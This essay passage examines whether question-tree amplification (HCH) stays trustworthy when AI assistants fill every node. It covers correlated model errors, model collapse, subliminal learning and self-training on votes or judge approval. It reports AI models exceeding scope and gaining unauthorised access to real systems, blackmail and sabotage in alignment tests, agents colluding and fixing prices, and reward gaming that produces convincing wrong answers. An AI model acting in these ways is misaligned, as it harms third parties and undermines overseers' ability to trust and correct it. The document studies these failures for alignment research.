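Training has developed more as Habryka predicted. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and *Recursive Agent Optimization* extends it to deciding when to delegate. Written reasoning has also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Christiano had allowed for some of this,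 since he expected models to need less written reasoning for questions of any fixed difficulty.

This matters more for the safety argument than whether splitting questions works. People may be able to read every sub-question in a tree, but if rewards for results have shaped how the model chooses sub-questions, a readable sub-question is no longer good evidence that the model asked what a human would ask.

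A test by the UK AI Security Institute also provides evidence against Christiano's expectation about unacceptable sub-plans. The testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

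### Alignment as a starting assumption

HCH starts with a person whom the designers already trust, and the argument is supposed to end with an aligned system. With assistants at every node, the designers have to trust the assistant before they start. If A is the assistant, the equation for HCH becomes

J(Q) = A(Q, J) for every question Q.

Marta doesn't appear in the equation. It still defines what a tree of assistants would answer, but any reason to want that answer has to come from what we know about A.

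This isn't necessarily circular, because developers might first establish that a fairly weak assistant behaves well on small tasks and start Cotra's induction from there. In 2023, Christiano described decomposition as the most plausible way of "bootstrapping subhuman systems into trusted superhuman systems". But the induction doesn't explain where the first assistant's good behaviour came from, whereas HCH started from a suitable person.

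Wei Dai pointed out in 2023 that Christiano had proposed resource-intensive defences against attacks on the nodes. He asked a defender of language agents why nobody was discussing the same problem for those agents. The defender replied that information security was important for every kind of AI, which is true but doesn't address the problem of a misleading argument inside an ordinary question. *Recursive Language Models* describes guardrails for its method as highly underexplored.

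### What alignment training can achieve

Without trusted people at the nodes, the tree depends on training to make its models trustworthy. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how well training does this. It tested older Claude models in fictional situations where an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

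Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of cases. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the assistant's decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

A much smaller set of training examples achieved the same result without resembling the test. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the model never has to resist a temptation of its own. The model trained on them also did better in a separate, broader audit than models trained on temptations like those in the test. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in another experiment.

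These results are good news for assistant nodes, because a tree will produce many situations that no developer anticipated. But they also depend on the assumption of alignment, because the researchers needed a fairly well-behaved assistant to produce a better one. A Claude model drafted the dilemmas, improved them, and rewrote the answers to fit the constitution more closely. Without the final rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they were trying to remove.

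Lindsey is more pessimistic overall. He says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found. Some of the training they studied carried over to new situations and some didn't, and a good score on the test was a poor guide to which training would carry over.

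### Consistency

An assistant might still deserve more trust than a person. People get tired, and they reason badly about some of the questions that matter most. Wei Dai asked in 2023 why HCH should be a good target when human reasoning is so unreliable, and mentioned people's overconfidence about morality. Developers can also test an assistant on a million questions and return it to the same state before each one, which nobody could do with a person.

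Hubinger, writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned, though he was still very worried about future models. He imagined choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would, and thought it would be a close call but that he would probably choose Claude. A median human is a lower standard than HCH requires, because Christiano's hopes rested on a person chosen for prudence and wisdom.

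Identical weights don't guarantee identical behavior. In one of their scenarios, Kutasov and colleagues changed only the AI's name, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the AI was called Claude. They think that under other names, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining to expect of AI characters. Similarly, almost all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, which didn't prepare it well for situations in which it could use tools. In a tree, a parent node writes its helper's instructions, and addressing the helper as "cost analyst 7" instead of Claude may make it less careful.

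A node can also act on false information about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A node deep in a tree usually knows about the outside world only from what its parent wrote, so it might easily be wrong about whether its actions have real effects.

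Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The four incidents amount to less than one per 100 million transcripts, whereas the UK institute's test produced unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because only about 2% of the transcripts showed signs of internet access, and far fewer would have offered any opportunity or reason to break into something. As with the audits of H', a good average record is therefore weak evidence of how a node will act in rare situations.

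### Whether safe motives have to be human

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 essay how human-like an AI's motives have to be for it to be safe. If he is right that they can be quite strange, an assistant node can be safe without Marta's good intentions.

Carlsmith was arguing against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect training to produce a tangle of alien drives that happen to lead to good behaviour in training, but to catastrophe once the AI is powerful enough. He accepts that even slightly wrong motives would be disastrous in an AI that pursued them over the long term without limit. But he thinks developers should build AI systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves more room for error. He compares these systems to image classifiers, which can make mistakes no human would make and still be reliable enough to use.

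On this view, the most important motives apply to actions rather than long-term results. An agent that refuses to lie will not tell one lie today to avoid telling five next week. An assistant could treat instructions the same way, by checking whether each action follows them. It could still work towards a distant goal, but only because it was instructed to. Designers can also limit the opportunities for harm, so the assistant's motives don't have to withstand every possible temptation.

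Carlsmith admits that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. He also discusses the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI barred from one route to a goal finds another that is just as bad. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AI systems smarter than people, and would want to move on from doing so quickly.

Question trees make that problem harder because they divide an action among several nodes. Suppose the assistants are not allowed to pressure anyone into working on Sundays. One node asks which employee would find it hardest to say no. Another asks how to word a request so that few people refuse it, and a third asks when contracts come up for renewal. Each of these nodes follows its instructions and does nothing that looks forbidden, but their combined answers form a plan for applying pressure, and only the node that combines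 them is in a position to notice.

Like Cohen and Hutter, Carlsmith sets a lower standard than the one HCH was meant to meet. A node that reliably refuses to seize power or resist correction could still weigh fairness against attendance in a way Marta would never accept, though this hardly matters for a tree that only estimates heating costs.

### Checking strong models with weaker ones

Another argument doesn't depend on HCH being good. Jan Leike, who co-led alignment research at OpenAI in 2023, wanted AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Christiano noted at the time that this plan also splits up tasks and trains increasingly capable models, but relies on a claim about attack and defence between a strong agent and a team of weaker ones. Leike framed the question as whether a clever model could get something harmful, such as malicious code, past a motivated human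 helped by a similarly clever model.

This requires less of the nodes. If Marta wants to know whether a wage estimate hides a cost, her helpers only have to find the hidden cost and tell her about it. They don't have to share her values, and a helper that was wrong about fairness could still do this well. But copies of one model may all miss the same cost or have the same reason not to report it. Leike's version also keeps a person at the top who wants to know the answer, which a tree made only of assistants lacks.

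Christiano also thought that if the checkers judge proposed actions before seeing the results, they may reject good ones, because the stronger model has information about the consequences that they lack. If they wait for the results, a model could get a high score by taking control of whatever measures them. He didn't think either problem was serious in 2023, but expected both to grow. He doubted that methods of this kind would keep working indefinitely without major new ideas, partly because a model can produce a long false argument in which nobody can find the error. Leike agreed that the methods might not scale forever, but didn't expect this to hold back alignment research for some time.

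Checking works best when it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the agents did no better when they started from the humans' ideas. The improvements held up on a test the agents hadn't trained against and on larger models. So assistants can do valuable work on alignment without imitating people or taking direction from them. But Chen and colleagues chose this problem partly because they could judge the methods with public benchmarks, and no benchmark can score the council's decision about its staff.

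### Limited ability as a reason for trust

Developers have begun to publish their reasons for trusting their own assistants. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misaligned aims that affect their behaviour in all contexts. It treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately, and lists as a limitation that such cases may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. This limitation is important for a question tree because the nodes create one another's contexts.

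In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure its methods would have detected a higher risk.

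Armstrong's point that most systems are aligned only at certain levels of power applies here. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, combining thousands of copies in a tree to exceed its present ability weakens the reason for trusting it.

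## Shared errors and training with no person in the loop

A tree of copies of one model can repeat the same mistake at every node, and so can a tree of copies of one person. If Marta always underestimates heating costs, she does so at every node, and asking her nine times won't help. HCH has this weakness by definition, so shared blind spots alone don't make a tree of models worse than HCH.

A model's blind spots differ from a person's, and they also differ in who can notice them. Marta's colleagues think differently from her, and the caretaker who reads the heating bills would see her mistake at once. Some of a model's blind spots are just as obvious to people. Others may be invisible to anyone who couldn't answer the question without help, and in those cases designers tend to ask another model.

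### What nine copies are worth

Suppose that each of n answers has an error with variance s² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter) and that any two errors have a correlation of r. The average of the answers then has an error with variance

[n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

More answers shrink only the part of the variance that contains n. With n = 9 and r = 0.5, the variance is 0.556 s². The average of m independent answers has a variance of s²/m, so nine correlated answers are worth 1/0.556, or about 1.8, independent ones. An unlimited number would be worth only 1/r, or two, independent answers. If a typical error on the heating bill is 30 euros, averaging nine independent estimates reduces it to 10 euros, while averaging nine estimates with this correlation reduces it to about 22.

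Averaging does nothing about a constant bias, such as a habit of leaving out holiday pay, which doesn't appear in the variance at all.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, which may limit the obvious remedy of putting different models at different nodes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

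The overlap can be even greater on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

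Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula above to work out how many independent judges a mixed panel is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

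Kohli estimates that ten people on the same task are equivalent to four to six independent judges. That comparison favours people because their own majority set the standard, so a mistake most of them made would have counted as correct. Still, every model was wrong by that standard on 51 of the 1,000 items, so someone outside the panel of models could sometimes see what all of them had missed.

Most of those models are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer ones, which had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on five small open-weight models had a correlation of only about 0.2. But on the same 400 pairs, the three stronger models' majority vote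 was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten weaker judges when ties counted as wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Nine forecasters are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, and to about 3.5 at 0.2. On these figures, a second person is a better check on Marta than a second model is on another model.

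### One model checking another

A checker that would have made the same mistake is likely to approve it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judging model overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underestimated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. That second error would hurt a scheme in which weaker models supervise a stronger one.

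Judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

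The earlier calculation of how faults add up assumed that each combining node would catch half the faulty answers it received. That share could be close to zero if the same model answers the leaf questions and combines the answers. For example, a model that omits holiday pay from a wage estimate at a leaf may also fail to flag the low figure when it combines the answers.

Mixing judges of different ability can help somewhat. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to a panel of six strong ones and raised its worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, though the majority vote improved only from 90.0% to 91.5%. They recommend measuring shared mistakes before relying on any panel, using a small set of trusted examples, which someone outside the panel has to supply.

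### Copies that act together

The formula describes copies that work separately and happen to make the same errors. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had acted together through a shared message board, which is evidence against treating copies as independent.

Agents can also coordinate without a private channel. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents sold the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents that could message one another privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, but even without private messages, agents matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

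The copies often make the same choice. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on one model began a software project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. The shared name did little harm, but Anthropic expects copies to repeat bad decisions just as readily. In one run of a test with a shared job queue, agents submitted 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

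Groups of copies can also ignore what only one of them knows. Anthropic gave each of four agents a different set of facts about two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four shared favored the wrong option. With most models, the group chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of cases. Human committees have the same weakness. In a question tree, the only fact against opening on Sundays might be found at just one of nine leaves and be ignored in the same way.

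### What fixes the result when nobody answers

The models stayed the same throughout all these experiments. In repeated distillation, each round trains a new model on the tree's answers and then uses that model at the nodes.

If one assistant A kept working at every node and every sub-question was smaller than its parent, A would determine all the answers. But suppose each new model M replaces the old one everywhere. The process settles when

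M(Q) = M(Q, M) for every question Q,

where M(Q, M) is the answer M gives with copies of itself to help. A model meets this condition if consulting itself never changes its mind. Neither Marta nor the truth appears in the equation, and a model that is consistently wrong can satisfy it. The same thing happened in the earlier calculation of a human's share in training, where a share of zero left an equation that every M satisfies.

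The equation for HCH has the same weakness when questions can lead back to themselves. One reader imagined a machine whose answer is that God exists but that nobody can communicate a proof. Anyone who consulted it and believed this would give the same answer to others, so the answer would support itself. The reader wondered whether an approximation built by training would reach the right solution, or fixed point. The reply was that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out and shouldn't expect a method to find the good one on its own.

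In HCH, a sensible person can do some of this work by answering easy questions unaided and refusing to repeat what she can't support. With no person in training, the result depends on the starting model and the training rule. A simple illustration has three copies of a model vote on a yes-or-no question, after which the next model learns to answer as the majority did. If the model says yes with probability q, the majority says yes with probability

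3q² − 2q³.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are that the library may require an unwilling colleague to work. After one round the share is 65%, and after six rounds it is 99.8%. If the share starts at 40%, it falls to 0.2% after six rounds. Starting points of 51% and 49% also lead to opposite policies, but more slowly. Each policy is a fixed point, and no round adds information about the colleague, the law or Marta's views.

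*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the majority. The model's most likely answer gains probability until the model is certain to give it, whether or not it is correct. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to other rewards that a model derives from its own confidence or consistency. They conclude that all of these rewards sharpen preferences the model already has.

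### Model collapse

A model trained on samples of an earlier model's output also loses some of what the earlier model would say. Suppose the old model raises some objection in one answer out of 100, and the new one learns from 100 of its answers. The chance that none of them contains the objection is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A new model that exactly matched a sample without the objection would never raise it, and neither would its successors.

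According to work cited in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), repeated losses of this kind contribute to model collapse, and regularly adding real data can prevent it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data.

Whether models collapse depends largely on whether developers discard the old data. If each round's output replaces the previous data, no real data remains after the first round. If developers keep all the data and add an equal batch each round, real data still makes up 10% of the total after nine rounds, though its share keeps falling towards zero. Like Turgeman and Tirer, *Position* (2025) argues that a shrinking share need not cause collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for well-behaved models, but shows that others collapse severely even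 when the data accumulates.

This kind of training therefore needs some outside data, though perhaps not a steady supply. What counts as real data depends on what the developer wants to preserve. Ordinary human text can keep a model's language varied and its facts sound, but it contains almost nothing about how Marta would weigh fairness against attendance. Only her own answers could preserve that judgment, and her old answers become less useful as the help she gets from the model changes.

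### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) describe in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a certain animal and had it write number sequences. A student model trained on the numbers picked up the preference, even though a filter had removed every reference to the animal.

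Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same initial weights. Tang and colleagues found exceptions using small models. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students came to favour the animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points in the probability of naming it. When their architectures differed, 14% did, and the median gain among those was 2.5 points.

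They also replaced the numbers in the sequences with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, and in another model family, 5% to 36% did. A reviewer could read every random sequence and find nothing wrong, because the trace is in the number frequencies across the whole set.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights alone. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions the model was given. One student originally named the wolf 9% of the time. After training, it did so 50% of the time with the instructions it had seen in training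 and 13% of the time without them. But Tang and colleagues got the effect while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't necessary for it.

This evidence is about preferences for things like animals, mostly in small models, and doesn't establish that bad intentions spread as easily. But a distilled question tree would provide the conditions in which the effect is strongest, because teacher and student would often be successive versions of one model, and the nodes might all have the same standing instructions. Reading the tree's answers and deleting suspicious ones would then not be enough. Developers would need to test the new model itself, including on subjects the answers never mentioned.

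### Rewarding agreement

Self-training on majority votes can work well, at least for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a mathematics model write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded those that reached the most common answer. On two sets of problems, the model improved about as much as one trained on the correct answers, and it roughly doubled its original score on separate tests.

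On a third set of problems, the model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while its reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. All its copies agreed, so it earned the highest possible reward. The researchers could keep the peak performance by stopping early, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

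He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every reward of this kind they tried. The timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on the training setup, though very small training sets avoided the fall. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable under majority voting, and only on mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys methods that intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched, but notes that the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

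Training on majority votes can work even though a vote can only strengthen what the model already favours. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain that each training step combines the lessons of many problems, and a problem's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, a hundred of them together are only about ten times as strong as one, while a hundred pushes in the same direction are a hundred times as strong. In one batch of 256 problems, the majority was wrong on 76, but the researchers estimated that the combined step made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

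This corrects the illustration with three voters, which treated each question separately. What the model learns from other questions can make a wrong majority right, but only if the errors are scattered. Wilson and colleagues could randomly mark up to 30% of answers wrongly without changing the direction of training. When they altered the same share by a single rule, which marked long correct answers as wrong and short incorrect ones as right, training lost that direction. A blind spot resembles that rule, because a model that always forgets holiday pay makes the same error on every wage question, and more questions only reinforce it. Even in Wilson and colleagues' main experiment, a model trained on correct answers finished ahead.

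### Rewarding a judge's approval

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, but many answers in a question tree are paragraphs of advice. Developers can have a model judge these instead. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics, where the researcher knew the true accuracy but the judge did not. One Qwen model wrote the answers, judged them and learned from its own verdicts. Zhou kept its accuracy low by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. The share of answers it passed as judge rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

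After training, the wrong answers were more convincing to other models as well as to the model that wrote them. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which had to be unanimous to accept an answer, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Training against such a panel didn't solve the problem either. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct ones, the judge didn't become more lenient and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

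The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a capable model has less room to mislead its judge. When the model could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was less than nine points. This is reassuring for easy questions but less so for HCH, which is meant for hard ones.

Zhou also found a remedy that needs no answer key. A judge told to redo the calculation with the proposed answer in view still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer before comparing the two cut this to about 1%, and the method also worked when Zhou used it as the training reward. So self-training with a model judge doesn't always need an outside check, provided the judge can solve the problem alone. If it makes the same mistake as the model it judges, it will still approve the wrong answer.

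If the judge answered a question of fairness before seeing the answer under review, its judgment would depend less on that answer. But the judge's own verdict would then become the standard, and if the judge is a copy of the model in training, this returns us to the equation in which M agrees with itself.

### Where a proof or a test replaces the person

A program can check the answers to some questions by fixed rules, without needing a person to establish that they are correct. For example, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, whatever a model or a person thinks of it.

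A test also changes the outcome of training. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts, and developers train the next model on the attempts that pass. In 100 attempts, the model has a 63% chance of at least one success. Each successful round makes further successes more likely, so models that start at 1% and at 40% can both end up near 100%. Unless the model never finds a valid proof, its starting point mostly affects how long training takes, whereas in the voting illustration the starting point determined which answer won.

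He and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rewards that rely on checking being easier than solving. In their experiments, training with these rewards kept improving without the collapse they saw elsewhere, though they call the evidence preliminary. They also discuss rewards for predicting existing text, which provides a standard that the model can't alter. But people wrote much of that text, so this option reintroduces a human source.

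A program that passes its tests by calculating the right wages may also do something the tests don't cover, which is why Yudkowsky valued exact imitation. Someone also has to decide what to prove or test. In mathematics, a person can often state the problem in a few lines and leave all the work to the tree, but for most decisions, stating the problem can't be separated so cleanly from solving it.

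### How much of Marta's question a test can settle

Someone can now check the answers to about five of the nine leaves in Marta's tree: those on Saturday visits, the experience of nearby towns, wages, heating costs and who would have to work the shift. A trial opening could show how many visitors switch to Sunday, which is another leaf, but the council would have to agree to the trial first. The other three are about what the library could give up, what would compensate the staff, and whether it may make someone who objects work the shift. Records and employment law can narrow the answers to these three but not settle them.

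The four combining nodes also depend on judgment. "Would enough people come?" can be answered by counting only after someone has decided how many are enough. Every checkable fact passes through these nodes before it reaches the council. This count of nodes is specific to the example, and in a tree for a mathematical conjecture nearly every node might be checkable. But Christiano proposed HCH as a model of a person's enlightened judgment, which requires more than reliable facts.

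Better training on checkable questions might still improve answers to questions that can't be checked. Wilson and colleagues found that learning carries over from one mathematics problem to another, and getting facts right removes one cause of bad advice. But on questions of fairness, no test would show whether the habits carried over from training moved the model's answers towards Marta's view or away from it.

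Developers could replace fairness with something measurable, such as the number of staff complaints. A model trained to keep complaints low might learn to give Sunday shifts to the people who never complain. A program can check that a rota never assigns a Sunday to anyone who has refused one, but someone must first decide that staff may refuse.
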